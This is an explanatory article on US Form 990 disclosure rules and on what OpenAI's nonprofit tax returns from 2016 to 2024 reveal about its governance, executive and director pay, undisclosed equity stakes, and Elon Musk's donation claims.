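# Form 990 disclosures as evidence on the governance of nonprofit AI labs

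## What Form 990 is and what nonprofits must make public

Form 990 is the annual information return that most tax-exempt organizations in the United States file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Organizations use it to report their activities, finances, governance and pay, and the public may read nearly all of it. The IRS reminds filers in its *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) that some people rely on the return as their main or only source of information about an organization.

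Form 990 matters to AI governance chiefly because of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A charity controls the company. The charity's returns, which begin with 2016, have been the main regular public record of who governs OpenAI, what those people earn and how its many entities connect.

Within OpenAI, only the nonprofit files Form 990. It was founded in 2015 as OpenAI Inc., a Delaware charity. From 2019 it had capped-profit subsidiaries, which limited the returns of investors and employees and left anything above the limit to the charity. A recapitalization completed on October 28, 2025 replaced the caps with ordinary equity in OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter). The charity became the OpenAI Foundation the same day.

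### Why the returns are public

Section 6033 of the Internal Revenue Code requires exempt organizations to file returns such as Form 990, and section 6104 makes what they file public. Before 1970, according to the IRS's *Publicity and Disclosure of Form 990*, the public had a right to see only Part II of a variant called Form 990-A and a separate return for certain trusts. For returns filed after December 31, 1969, section 6104(b) made public the information that section 6033 requires.

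The Tax Reform Act of 1969 made that change, after years of congressional inquiry into private foundations. Congress wanted more current information about more organizations, and wanted state officials and the public to have it too. The usual justification for public disclosure is that taxpayers subsidize charities through tax exemptions and donors' deductions, so they are entitled to ask what charities do with the money.

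Congress later made copies easier to get. According to FindLaw's *New Treasury Department Rules Governing Public Disclosure of Information by Tax-Exempt Organizations*, a 1996 Act required organizations other than private foundations to provide copies of their three most recent returns, and a 1998 Act extended the requirement to private foundations. The IRS applied the new rules to requests received after June 8, 1999.

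### Who files, and for which entity

An organization generally files the full Form 990 if its gross receipts for the year reach $200,000 or its total assets reach $500,000. If it is below both thresholds, it may file the shorter Form 990-EZ. If its gross receipts are normally $50,000 or less, it only has to submit an electronic notice, Form 990-N. Churches and some government bodies file none of these. Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, file Form 990-PF, which lists their large donors and grant recipients.

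The asset test has mattered for OpenAI's nonprofit. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit returns, lists revenue of $11,728 for 2021 and total assets of almost $20 million. The nonprofit also could not file the electronic notice that year, because the IRS averages receipts over several years and its revenue two years earlier was $31.9 million.

Each return covers one legal entity, the organization that files it. The IRS does not let a charity file a consolidated return that includes another organization with its own tax number, apart from group returns for local affiliates and a few other exceptions. The charity's return includes everything that belongs to a wholly owned company that tax law treats as its branch (a "disregarded entity"), and the charity's share of the income and assets of any partnership. It excludes the revenue, spending and payroll of any subsidiary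 that pays tax as a corporation.

Such a subsidiary appears in the return as a related organization. The term covers an entity that controls the filing organization, one that the filing organization controls, and one under common control with it. The test of control varies with the kind of entity:

- Over a nonprofit, control means the power to appoint or remove a majority of the board, or a majority of seats held by the parent's own people.
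- Over a corporation, it means more than half of the stock, by votes or by value.
- Over a partnership, including a limited liability company taxed as one, it means more than half of the profits or capital, or a position as one of three or fewer managing partners.

Under Form 990's rules, a charity can control a partnership while owning only a small share of it. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit reported for 2024 that it was managing partner of the capped-profit entities and that its own investment interest in them was small.

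### The parts of the form

The core of the return has twelve parts, which every filer completes. Lettered schedules follow. In Part IV the organization works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and a "Yes" generally obliges it to attach the matching schedule. These are the parts that bear most on governance:

| Part | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Part I, summary | What does the organization do, and what were its totals for revenue, spending and assets? |
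| Part III, line 1 | What is the organization's mission? |
| Part VI | Who governs the organization, how many directors are independent, and which policies does it have? |
| Part VII | Who are the directors, officers and best-paid staff, and what did they earn? |
| Part X, balance sheet | What did the organization own and owe at the start and end of the year? |
| Schedule A | Why does the charity count as a public charity and not as a private foundation? |
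| Schedule B | Who gave the large contributions, and how much? |
| Schedule J | How does the pay of the higher-paid people break down, and how did the organization set it? |
| Schedule L | Which loans, grants and business deals did the organization have with its insiders? |
| Schedule O | What explanations lie behind the answers given elsewhere? |
| Schedule R | What are the related organizations, and what dealings did the filing organization have with them? |

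Because the checklist decides which schedules a charity attaches, a missing schedule is also evidence. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 has no Schedule B and no Schedule L. Schedule B is missing because the charity received $4,433 in contributions that year, and charities only have to list donors who gave at least $5,000. The missing Schedule L is weaker evidence, because it rests on the charity's own "No" to questions about dealings with insiders, and many dealings fall below the reporting thresholds. For example, a payment to a law firm in which a director holds more than 35% is reportable only above $100,000.

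In Part I of Form 990, an organization may describe either its mission or its most significant activities. In Part III, it must give the mission as it appears in its mission statement or as its governing body has otherwise adopted it, and must write "None" if the governing body has adopted no mission. The wording in Part III is therefore better evidence of what a board has formally endorsed.

The IRS added Part VI, the governance section, when it redesigned Form 990 for the 2008 tax year. This was the first overhaul since 1979, and the older form dealt mostly with money. All of OpenAI's returns postdate the redesign, so a reader can compare the answers from year to year.

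The board count in Part VI is the number of voting members on the last day of the tax year. The count of independent members depends on a test with four conditions, all of which must hold for the whole year:

1. Neither the organization nor a related organization paid the director as an officer or employee, and no outside party paid the director for services to them in a way that the organization must report in Part VII.
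2. The director did not receive more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor.
3. Neither the director nor a family member had a dealing with the organization that belongs on Schedule L.
4. Neither had a dealing with a related organization that would belong on that organization's Schedule L, if it had to file one.

A director can receive reasonable fees for serving on the board, or donate any amount to the organization, and still count as independent. The organization may rely on directors' answers to an annual questionnaire, so the number of independent directors it reports is largely based on what directors say about themselves.

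Form 990 states that its questions about conflict-of-interest, whistleblower and similar policies concern "policies not required by the Internal Revenue Code". A charity must answer these questions, but it can answer "No" to all of them without breaking tax law. The IRS asks because it considers that such policies generally improve tax compliance, and that their absence gives insiders opportunities to profit at the charity's expense. A "Yes" means that the board, or a committee the board had authorized to do so, adopted the policy by the end of the year and that the policy covered the whole organization.

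A nonprofit must state on Form 990 whether it gave its board a complete copy of the return before filing. In one IRS example, a preparer emails the finished return to every director and none of them reviews it. The organization can still answer "Yes", provided that it describes the lack of review on Schedule O.

In Part VII, the organization must list every current director and officer, regardless of pay. It must also list key employees paid more than $150,000 and its five highest-paid other employees above $100,000. It lists former officers and former top staff if they received more than $100,000, and former directors if they received more than $10,000 for that role. These figures include pay from related organizations, which is reported in a separate column, so the form shows a director's pay even if all of it comes from a subsidiary. Schedule J gives more detail on pay for the former insiders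 listed and for anyone whose total exceeds $150,000.

Schedule A calculates how much of a charity's support comes from the public. A charity that depends on donations normally keeps its public charity status if that share is at least a third over five years. Gifts from one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of total support. For 2020 to 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit reported public support of $7,693,730 out of $8,868,826, or 86.75%. A charity that loses its public charity status becomes a private foundation and must publicly disclose its donors' names.

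### What the public may see

An exempt organization must show its annual returns, with all schedules and attachments, to anyone who asks. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, each return must be available for three years from its due date, including any extension, or from the actual filing date if that is later. In practice, this covers the last three returns. The organization must also show its exemption application, which for a charity is Form 1023, along with the supporting documents and the IRS's letters about it. Charities must also disclose Form 990-T, where they report income from business unrelated to their purpose.

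An organization should normally provide copies of the documents the same day to anyone who asks at its office, and it has 30 days to fulfill a written request. It may charge a reasonable fee for copying and postage. If it posts the documents online, it does not have to send copies, but it must still let people inspect them at its office. The IRS also supplies copies. ProPublica keeps OpenAI's returns back to 2016, including early ones the charity itself no longer has to provide. ProPublica cautions that its listing may not reflect amended returns.

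The main information withheld from the public is the identity of a public charity's donors. The IRS's *Forms, Schedules, and Instructions for U.S. Tax-Exempt Returns* confirms that charities must still give the IRS the names and addresses of their large contributors on Schedule B. Charities may remove both from the public copy, but the amount each contributor gave stays public unless it would clearly identify them.

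Federal tax law does not generally require a charity to show anyone its bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements. The charity must state on Schedule O whether it made them available during the year and, if so, how, but it may answer that it made none available. However, any of these documents that it attached to its Form 1023 are public along with the application, so a reader can often find the founding versions. The charity need only describe significant later changes on Schedule O, and with few exceptions it does not attach the new text.

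### Deadlines and penalties

The return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the tax year ends, which is May 15 for an organization on the calendar year. An organization can request an automatic six-month extension, which moves the date to November 15, or to the next business day if that falls on a weekend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed its 2024 return on Monday, November 17, 2025, the last day the extension allowed, when events from January 2024 were already 22 months old.

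The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 requires organizations to file electronically for tax years that begin after July 1, 2019. For a calendar-year charity, the rule starts with the 2020 return. If an organization files on paper instead, the IRS treats the return as never filed. The Act also requires the IRS to release the electronic returns in machine-readable form, which lets outsiders search and compare them in bulk.

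The IRS can charge $25 a day for a late return, up to $13,000 or 5% of the year's gross receipts, whichever is less. The rate is $130 a day, up to $65,000, for organizations with gross receipts above $1,309,500. The same penalties apply to incomplete or incorrect returns, and the IRS can waive them for reasonable cause. If the organization then misses a deadline to correct the return, the people responsible owe $10 a day, up to $6,500 in total. Since 2018 the IRS has also sent defective returns back. An organization avoids the penalty if it supplies a complete and accurate return within 10 days of the date on the accompanying letter, according to the IRS page *Annual exempt organization return*, which still lists older, lower penalty rates.

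The penalty scale for late returns depends only on the filing organization's own receipts, regardless of the size of the companies it controls. OpenAI's nonprofit reported gross receipts of $691,271 for 2024. At current rates, an organization of that size would owe at most $13,000 for a late return, and would reach that maximum after 520 days.

An organization that files nothing for three consecutive years automatically loses its exemption, and an officer who willfully files a false return risks a fine or prison. The penalty for refusing to show a return to the public is $25 a day, up to $13,000 per return. The same daily penalty applies to withholding an exemption application, but without a cap. Willful refusal in either case adds $5,000.

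## Pay of officers, staff and directors, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI's nonprofit reported the pay of its directors, officers and best-paid staff in each of its returns for 2016 to 2024. The early returns list many of the researchers who built the lab, and they gave outsiders rare information about what AI researchers were paid. From 2019, most of this pay came from OpenAI's companies, and researchers gradually dropped off the lists. Some executives also acquired equity worth far more than their salaries, but the returns give only a starting value of zero for that equity.

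### How the form divides pay

Part VII has three columns for pay. Column D lists what the filing organization paid a person, and column E lists what related organizations paid. Both use the amounts that payers must report to the government on Form W-2 for employees and on Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC for directors and contractors. Column F is an estimate of other compensation from all of these organizations, such as health insurance and employer retirement contributions. Press reports usually add the three columns together.

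Columns D and E are fairly reliable for cash pay because they are based on W-2s and 1099s. An employer that understated a salary in Part VII would contradict a figure it had already given the government. The columns are a poor guide to equity, since a grant that creates no taxable wages in a given year adds nothing to either one.

Schedule J breaks down the compensation of higher-paid people into base pay, bonuses, other cash, deferred pay and untaxed benefits. For 2023, OpenAI listed Chris Clark, the nonprofit's secretary and treasurer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist at the time. For 2024, it added Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In both years, it reported only base pay and untaxed benefits for each person listed.

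The only staff Part VII covers are the filing organization's own, so it leaves out a researcher who works solely for a subsidiary, however high their salary. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, does not appear in any of the nine years' lists.

### Researchers' pay in the first returns

In 2016 the nonprofit paid Sutskever $1,900,000 and Ian Goodfellow, another prominent researcher, $808,243. The New York Times brought both figures to wide attention in April 2018, more than 15 months after the year ended. Metz (2018), whose article The Independent reprinted as *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, described the tax return as "little-noticed". OpenAI had recruited both men from Google. Goodfellow's pay covered only March onward, and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel received $425,000 after joining in June, on leave from the University of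 California, Berkeley. Metz noted that all three amounts included signing bonuses.

The story presented the return as new evidence of what organizations worldwide were paying for a scarce skill. It cited an estimate that 22,000 people had the training for serious AI research, about double the number a year earlier. In a passage excerpted in the blog post *Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy* (2023), Sutskever said he and others had turned down offers of "multiple times the dollar amount" they accepted at OpenAI. The story also warned that OpenAI's figures might understate what AI researchers could earn, because a nonprofit cannot offer stock options.

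MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* reports that OpenAI spent $11 million in its first year, more than $7 million of it on salaries and benefits.

The return is good evidence that even a charity had to pay seven figures to hire a leading researcher away from Google. It is weaker evidence of the going rate, because the highest figures belong to a handful of people and include one-time bonuses, and Sutskever is the only source for the claim about rival offers.

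Later returns show how much the bonuses mattered. Sutskever's reported pay had fallen to $748,908 in 2017 before he told the Times that he expected salaries at OpenAI to rise, and it fell to $175,000 in 2018. John Schulman, a senior researcher, received $275,000 in 2016, $718,728 in 2017 and $541,667 in 2018. In 2018, five members of the research staff each earned more than twice as much as Sutskever or Brockman, including Dario Amodei, who received $384,167 and later co-founded the rival lab Anthropic.

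### From the nonprofit to its companies

The table below gives the cash pay (columns D and E together) of three of OpenAI's founders, based on ProPublica's listing. The last column gives the nonprofit's own total spending on salaries, excluding benefits and payroll taxes.

| Year | Sutskever | Brockman | Altman | Nonprofit's salary spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,900,000 | $175,000 | $0 | $6,653,149 |
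| 2017 | $748,908 | $264,201 | $0 | $14,640,140 |
| 2018 | $175,000 | $175,000 | $0 | $13,190,441 |
| 2019 | $263,441 | $41,692 | $24,143 | −$994,706 |
| 2020 | $298,372 | $55,108 | $55,108 | $613,861 |
| 2021 | $278,609 | $57,442 | $58,333 | $270,448 |
| 2022 | $312,849 | $95,659 | $62,400 | $98,600 |
| 2023 | $300,000 | $65,000 | $64,957 | $0 |
| 2024 | $108,149 | $240,176 | $65,638 | $12,933 |

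All the cash in the first three columns came from the nonprofit through 2018 and from related organizations from 2020 on. In 2019 many people were paid by both. Schulman, for example, earned $216,667 from the nonprofit and $250,265 from related organizations. The negative salary figure for that year probably reflects a credit for payroll costs that another OpenAI entity took over.

The nonprofit moved its staff gradually. It paid several technical and policy staff in 2020, two technical staff in 2021 and one in 2022. It reported two employees for 2023 and one for 2024. The returns for 2023 and 2024 therefore contain no information about the pay of any researcher except Sutskever, whom the nonprofit had to list because he was or had been a director.

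An amount in column E does not prove that a for-profit company paid the person. Clark received $164,871 from a related organization in 2016, and David Lansky, the nonprofit's general counsel, received $52,019 from one in 2017. Both payments came before OpenAI adopted its capped-profit structure.

The split between columns D and E also depends on how the entities share the cost of a person's pay. OpenAI said on its 2024 Schedule O that a related organization set Clark's pay and that the nonprofit bore a "modest portion" of it, based on a conservative estimate of his time. The nonprofit paid about 7% of his cash compensation, although OpenAI reported that he spent a quarter of his hours working for it (10 a week, compared with 30 for related organizations).

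In some years the pay attributed to the nonprofit does not match its own accounts. For 2022, Part VII attributes $170,000 of pay to the nonprofit, but its total spending on salaries and benefits was $129,205. For 2023, Part VII attributes $53,720 to it, nearly all of it Clark's, but the expense statement shows zero. A likely explanation is reimbursement, since OpenAI stated for 2023 that a related organization "paid or reimbursed" its officers' compensation. The columns alone are therefore not reliable evidence of who ultimately paid a salary.

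### Sam Altman's reported pay

Altman received nothing in the first three returns. His pay began in 2019, with $24,143 in cash and $3,957 in other compensation, all from related organizations. The totals for the last three years are:

- **2022:** $62,400 in cash plus $11,146 in other compensation, or $73,546.
- **2023:** $64,957 plus $11,044, or $76,001.
- **2024:** $65,638 plus $48,036, or $113,674.

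The cash figures fit what Altman has said about his salary. *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows* (Carson and Metz, 2024) quotes his remark that he gets "whatever the minimum for health insurance is". The $62,400 for 2022 equaled California's minimum salary at the time for a full-time employee of a larger employer who was exempt from overtime rules.

Altman's total pay rose by half from 2023 to 2024, but his cash pay rose by $681. Almost all of the increase was in column F, which more than quadrupled. For most of the executives in Part VII, Schedule J would show whether the column F amount was deferred pay or untaxed benefits. Altman's total was below the $150,000 threshold, so Schedule J has no row for him, and the return does not show what the $48,036 was.

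OpenAI also disclosed little about how it set Altman's pay. Part VI requires a charity to state whether independent people reviewed and approved its chief executive's pay, using data on comparable jobs and recording the decision at the time. OpenAI answered "No" for 2023 and "Yes" for 2024. A charity that answers "Yes" must describe the process on Schedule O, where OpenAI wrote only that a related organization had paid Altman. In Schedule J, it said that the nonprofit's compensation committee had set and approved his pay "in a prior year", without naming the year.

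### Profits interests and the value of zero

In a separate question on Schedule J, the organization must state whether anyone listed in Part VII took part in an equity-based pay arrangement, either at the organization itself or at a related one. If so, it must "list the persons and provide the applicable amounts".

OpenAI answered "Yes" for 2024. It explained that three people listed in Part VII held profits interests issued by a related organization, which generally vested as the holder continued to work there. It did not name the people or the issuer, and it gave no amounts for their interests. The only figure is in a general statement that profits interests have a liquidation value of $0 when granted. The 2023 return gives the same explanation for three unnamed people.

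A profits interest is a right to share in a partnership's future profits and growth. The zero comes from a test in 1993 IRS guidance, Revenue Procedure 93-27. The test is whether the new holder would receive anything if the partnership sold all its assets at market value on the day of the grant, paid its debts and distributed the rest. If so, the grant is a capital interest, and its value is normally taxable as pay. If not, it is a profits interest, and the IRS generally does not tax the person for receiving it in return for services to the partnership.

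For example, a partnership worth $1 billion might grant an employee 1% of any value above that level. If the partnership liquidated the same day, its existing owners would take the whole $1 billion and the employee would get nothing, so the interest's liquidation value at grant is $0. If the partnership later grew to $11 billion, the interest would be worth 1% of the added $10 billion, or $100 million.

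The rule does not cover an interest in a nearly certain stream of income, one that the holder disposes of within two years, or a limited partner's interest in a publicly traded partnership. For interests that vest over time, the IRS applies the liquidation test on the date of the grant under Revenue Procedure 2001-43, even if the holder has not yet earned the right to keep the interest. Vesting is not a taxable event either, provided that the partnership and the holder treat the holder as an owner from the date of the grant.

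This is why such an interest can be missing from columns D and E. Neither the grant nor the vesting creates wages to report on a W-2. Any later profits are the holder's income as a partner, which the partnership reports on a different tax form.

The zero is therefore correct for tax purposes, but it does not estimate what anyone would have paid for the interest. A share in the future gains of a fast-growing company has a market value from the first day, as a stock option does even when its exercise price equals the current share price. The tax rule also does not explain why the names are missing, because the instruction to list the people applies whatever their interests were worth.

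In both years OpenAI reported that only four people listed in Part VII spent any working time at related organizations: Altman, Brockman, Clark and Sutskever. Altman has repeatedly said he owns no equity in OpenAI. If that is right, the three holders were most likely Brockman, Clark and Sutskever.

### What the executives' equity was worth

Much better evidence emerged in May 2026, when OpenAI's founders testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (Associated Press, 2026). That was about 3.5% of OpenAI at its valuation of $852 billion. He also testified that he had not personally invested any money in the company.

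Brockman's cash and benefits across all nine returns total $1.39 million. His stake in May 2026 was worth more than 20,000 times that. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer questioned him about a 2017 journal entry in which he had written "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" His cash pay in the 2017 return was $264,201.

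A week later Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, testified that his own stake was worth about $7 billion (Reuters, 2026). That made him one of the largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). His reported pay and benefits from 2016 to 2024 total $4.56 million, more than 40% of it from 2016.

These values do not apply directly to 2023 or 2024. Sutskever put his stake at about $5 billion in November 2025, so it had gained roughly 40% in six months. The October 2025 recapitalization had also changed the form of the equity. Estimates of Brockman's fortune vary too. Park (2026), in *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*, put it at $25.5 billion in September 2026 for the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. But no plausible adjustment would reduce equity on this scale to near the cash amounts in the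 returns.

Equity was also a large part of pay for ordinary staff. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's stock-based compensation at an average of $1.5 million per employee and a total of about 46% of the company's annual revenue.

Altman confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and later gave early employees equity interests he held that were worth "a multiple of that". An interest held through an outside investor is not pay from OpenAI, so it would not belong in Part VII, whatever its value.

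### How to read the "modest salary" stories

When the 2023 return came out in November 2024, Carson and Metz reported for Bloomberg that Altman had received "a modest $76,001". This is the correct sum of the cash and other compensation in Part VII. The article also included Altman's statement that he owned no equity, and reported that OpenAI had discussed giving him a stake as part of a possible change to a for-profit business.

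The reporters gave Sutskever's total as $322,201 and warned that some people's compensation "could be much higher" because the filing did not include equity. They identified Aestas LLC, one of the related organizations on Schedule R, as the entity that oversaw employee and investor equity. They did not mention that Schedule J confirmed equity awards for three people listed in Part VII.

These stories seem to be right about cash, but the returns are not enough to resolve the question of equity. For Altman, the reported total may be close to everything OpenAI paid him, if his denials are accurate. For Brockman and Sutskever, it was a tiny fraction of what they gained from their work at OpenAI. Sutskever's Part VII total for 2023 was nearly four times Brockman's, but Brockman's stake later proved to be worth about four times as much as Sutskever's.

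If OpenAI had named the three holders, as the form instructs, anyone could have checked in November 2024 whether Altman was among them. The names would have been useful even without dollar amounts, because his lack of equity was part of how he presented his role as head of a company controlled by a charity.

### Directors' pay

For 2023, OpenAI reported $0 in pay for its board chair, Bret Taylor, and for two other outside directors, Adam D'Angelo and Lawrence Summers. For 2024, it reported $140,000 each for Taylor and D'Angelo and $143,702 for Summers. Taylor and Summers joined the board on November 29, 2023, so their 2023 figures cover only about a month. D'Angelo served throughout both years, so his pay is the clearest evidence of a change in practice.

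Five other outside directors joined during 2024. Sue Desmond-Hellmann received $140,000, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo $127,500 each, Paul Nakasone $99,030 and Zico Kolter $53,494. Together the eight outside directors received $971,226. OpenAI reported that each worked five hours a week, up from three for the outside directors of 2023, so a fee of $140,000 works out to roughly $540 an hour.

Some directors were paid before 2024, but that was the first year in which every outside director received a fee. ProPublica's listing shows that Shivon Zilis, a technology executive, received $200,000 in 2020, $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. Will Hurd, a former congressman, received $67,433 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. The first of Zilis's payments came from the nonprofit itself and the rest from related organizations. The amounts alone do not show whether the two were paid for serving on the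 board or for other work. Most of their fellow directors, including Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Reid Hoffman, received nothing in any year.

All of the 2024 fees came from a related organization not named in the return. OpenAI reported no hours of work for related organizations by any of the eight, so the fees were apparently for governing the nonprofit. The arrangement spared the nonprofit an expense larger than its entire revenue for the year, $691,271. It also meant that the board members were receiving fees from a business they supervised.

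## Checking Elon Musk's donation claims against the returns

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, sat on its board until February 2018 and provided some of its early funding. He has variously put his donations at $100 million, roughly $50 million and, in court in 2026, $38 million. The public copies of OpenAI's returns give the total donations for each year without naming donors. Each total limits what any one person can have given that year. In 2023 the technology news site TechCrunch combined those totals with other organizations' returns to narrow down Musk's share.

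### How much the nonprofit raised

The table uses the contributions in ProPublica's listing.

| Year | Contributions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13,784,637 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $47,013,192 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $96,930,989 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $130,510,989 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $133,172,450 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $133,175,516 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $133,177,127 |
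| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $138,200,286 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $138,204,719 |

Donors gave OpenAI about $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019, or 94% of the nine-year total. That amount is 13% of the $1 billion its backers reportedly pledged when it launched in 2015.

OpenAI explained the larger number in a public reply to Musk's lawsuit. It wrote that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them by email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment. The nonprofit raised more than the $100 million first planned, but far less than the $1 billion announced.

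The balance sheet also suggests that the $1 billion was never a set of binding promises. A charity that uses accrual accounting normally records an unconditional pledge as an asset when the donor makes it. At the end of 2016, OpenAI's total assets were $2,662,055.

In the same reply, OpenAI said that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. This fits the returns, because if other donors gave more than $90 million of the $133.2 million received through 2022, Musk gave less than $43.2 million. OpenAI produced both sets of figures, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent.

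### Musk's changing figures

In March 2023 Musk tweeted that he was confused about how "a non-profit to which I donated ~$100M" had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, Fortune (2023) reported. A week later he wrote that he had donated "the first $100 million". In May he told CNBC that he did not know the exact number but that it was "on the order of $50 million", according to the Tribune.

The timing of the donations makes a $100 million gift from Musk unlikely, though the yearly totals do not rule it out. It would have been 77% of everything the nonprofit raised through 2019. By the end of 2017, less than two months before Musk left the board, the nonprofit had received $47.0 million from all its donors combined. He would have had to give at least $53 million after that date to reach $100 million, and at least $3 million to reach $50 million.

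Musk's claim about "the first $100 million" is wrong if taken literally. The running total did not pass $100 million until 2019, so Musk would have had to be the only donor for the first three years, but Altman also gave. According to TechStory, Altman lent $3.75 million and later forgave the loan, for a total gift of $3,784,637. The nonprofit's contributions for 2016 exceed that amount by exactly $10,000,000. This suggests that OpenAI counted Altman's gift in 2016 and that all other donors together gave $10 million that year.

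### Matching donors' returns to OpenAI's

To check Musk's claims further, a researcher needs the donors' names, which the public copy of Schedule B leaves out. In OpenAI's public copy for 2023, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces the amount as well as the name.

The way around this is to look at the other end of the gift. A private foundation must list its grant recipients on Form 990-PF, and a public charity that files the full Form 990 lists its larger US grants on Schedule I. If a foundation gave money to OpenAI, the gift should therefore appear by name in the foundation's own return. TechCrunch used this method in its 2023 investigation, which worked roughly as follows:

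1. Add up the contributions in OpenAI's returns. TechCrunch got $133.2 million through 2021, the same as the running total above.
2. Search the returns of foundations linked to known backers for grants to OpenAI or to an organization that might have passed the money on.
3. Check the intermediary's return for a matching grant to OpenAI.
4. Subtract the gifts that belong to other donors. Whatever remains is the most that Musk could have given.

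According to Business2Community, an investigation traced money from the Musk Foundation to OpenAI through YC Org, a charity linked to Y Combinator. It also found that YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research lab, had given OpenAI nothing. Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI*, a profile in a commercial database of nonprofits, lists a grant of $16,028,500 from YC Org to OpenAI in 2017, which was 48% of OpenAI's contributions that year.

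The Tribune reports that TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to Musk. YC Org's whole grant cannot be credited to him, because money from different donors mixes once it reaches an intermediary. TechStory reports that the foundation of Reid Hoffman, another early backer, gave YC $1 million in 2016, and considers it highly likely that this money also went on to OpenAI. Musk's $15 million and the foundation's $1 million would together account for almost all of the $16,028,500.

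TechCrunch's investigation also found that Musk could not have given more than $57.4 million, according to *Elon Musk Archive*, a page of short news items (Lopatto and Kastrenakes, 2023). If TechCrunch reached that limit by subtracting other donors' gifts from its own total of $133.2 million, it must have attributed about $75.8 million to them.

The lower limit is better supported than the upper one. It rests on documents that name both the giver and the recipient, although the link through YC Org requires some inference. The upper limit depends on crediting every other gift to the right person. If some of the money that TechCrunch assigned to others originally came from Musk, the true maximum would be higher.

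Some kinds of gifts leave no trail for this method to follow:

- **Personal gifts:** If someone pays a charity from their own bank account, the only tax return of theirs that mentions it is their personal one, which is confidential.
- **Donor-advised funds:** These are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction and later recommends grants. The sponsor's return names the recipient of each grant but not the account holder who recommended it. If a private foundation pays into such an account, its Form 990-PF names only the sponsor.

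The public filings therefore left open a range from $15 million to $57.4 million, and the gap between those figures is not evidence that Musk exaggerated by that amount. The filings ruled out $100 million but were compatible with the $50 million he mentioned on CNBC.

### The figure in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's donations became part of his lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. His side argued that Altman and others "stole a charity", according to Michigan Public (2026). He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and reverse the for-profit structure, and testified that he had been "a fool" to put money into OpenAI.

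OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed Musk on whether he had backed away from his early financial commitment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk conceded that he had spoken of committing up to $1 billion and said he had also contributed his reputation and the company's name. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers directed him to answer the question, he put his contribution "in monetary terms" at $38 million, according to techyes.pages.dev's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes* (2026).

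This is the best available figure, because Musk gave it under oath and it was less favorable to him than his earlier claims. It lies between TechCrunch's two limits and below the maximum OpenAI stated. It also implies that other donors gave about $95.2 million of the contributions through 2022, which is consistent with OpenAI's "more than $90M".

If the donation figure is right, Musk provided 29% of what the nonprofit raised from 2016 to 2019, which makes him a major donor, although others supplied most of the money. The returns cannot confirm the exact amount. They also would not count his reputation or his choice of name, because Form 990 excludes donated services from contributions.

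### Testing the public support figure

Donor anonymity also makes it hard to check the public support figure on Schedule A, because the calculation depends on who the donors were. OpenAI reported 86.75% for 2020 to 2024, far above the one-third threshold.

For these five years, the 2% limit on what counts from any one private donor was about $177,377. The charity must subtract the total above that limit on line 5 of the schedule. OpenAI subtracted nothing, even though it received $5,023,159 in 2023 alone.

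Suppose that all of the 2023 money came from one private donor:

- The contributions from the other four years add up to $2,670,571.
- Only $177,377 of the 2023 money counts, which brings public support to $2,847,948.
- Dividing by total support of $8,868,826 gives 32.1%.

One-third of total support is $2,956,275, so the charity would have missed the line by about $108,000.

The result is sensitive to the assumption. If two private donors had given half each, each donor's gifts could count up to the limit, and the share would be 34.1%, enough to pass. The calculation also counts the whole $2,661,461 received in 2020 as public support. If that money had come from a single, different private donor, the share would fall to about 4.1%.

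OpenAI's nonprofit could still have qualified as a public charity with a result below one-third. A charity can qualify with at least 10% public support if other circumstances show that it is publicly supported. It can also qualify on the previous year's percentage, which was 98.78% for OpenAI, but that figure is also correct only if no private donor exceeded the limit.

The earlier returns make the zeros more surprising. In the 2022 return, OpenAI subtracted almost $40 million for large donors.

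| Return | Years covered | Contributions | Limit per private donor | Subtracted for large donors | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2018–2022 | $86,163,935 | $1,727,653 | $39,825,320 | 53.64% |
| 2023 | 2019–2023 | $41,269,297 | $835,545 | $0 | 98.78% |
| 2024 | 2020–2024 | $7,693,730 | $177,377 | $0 | 86.75% |

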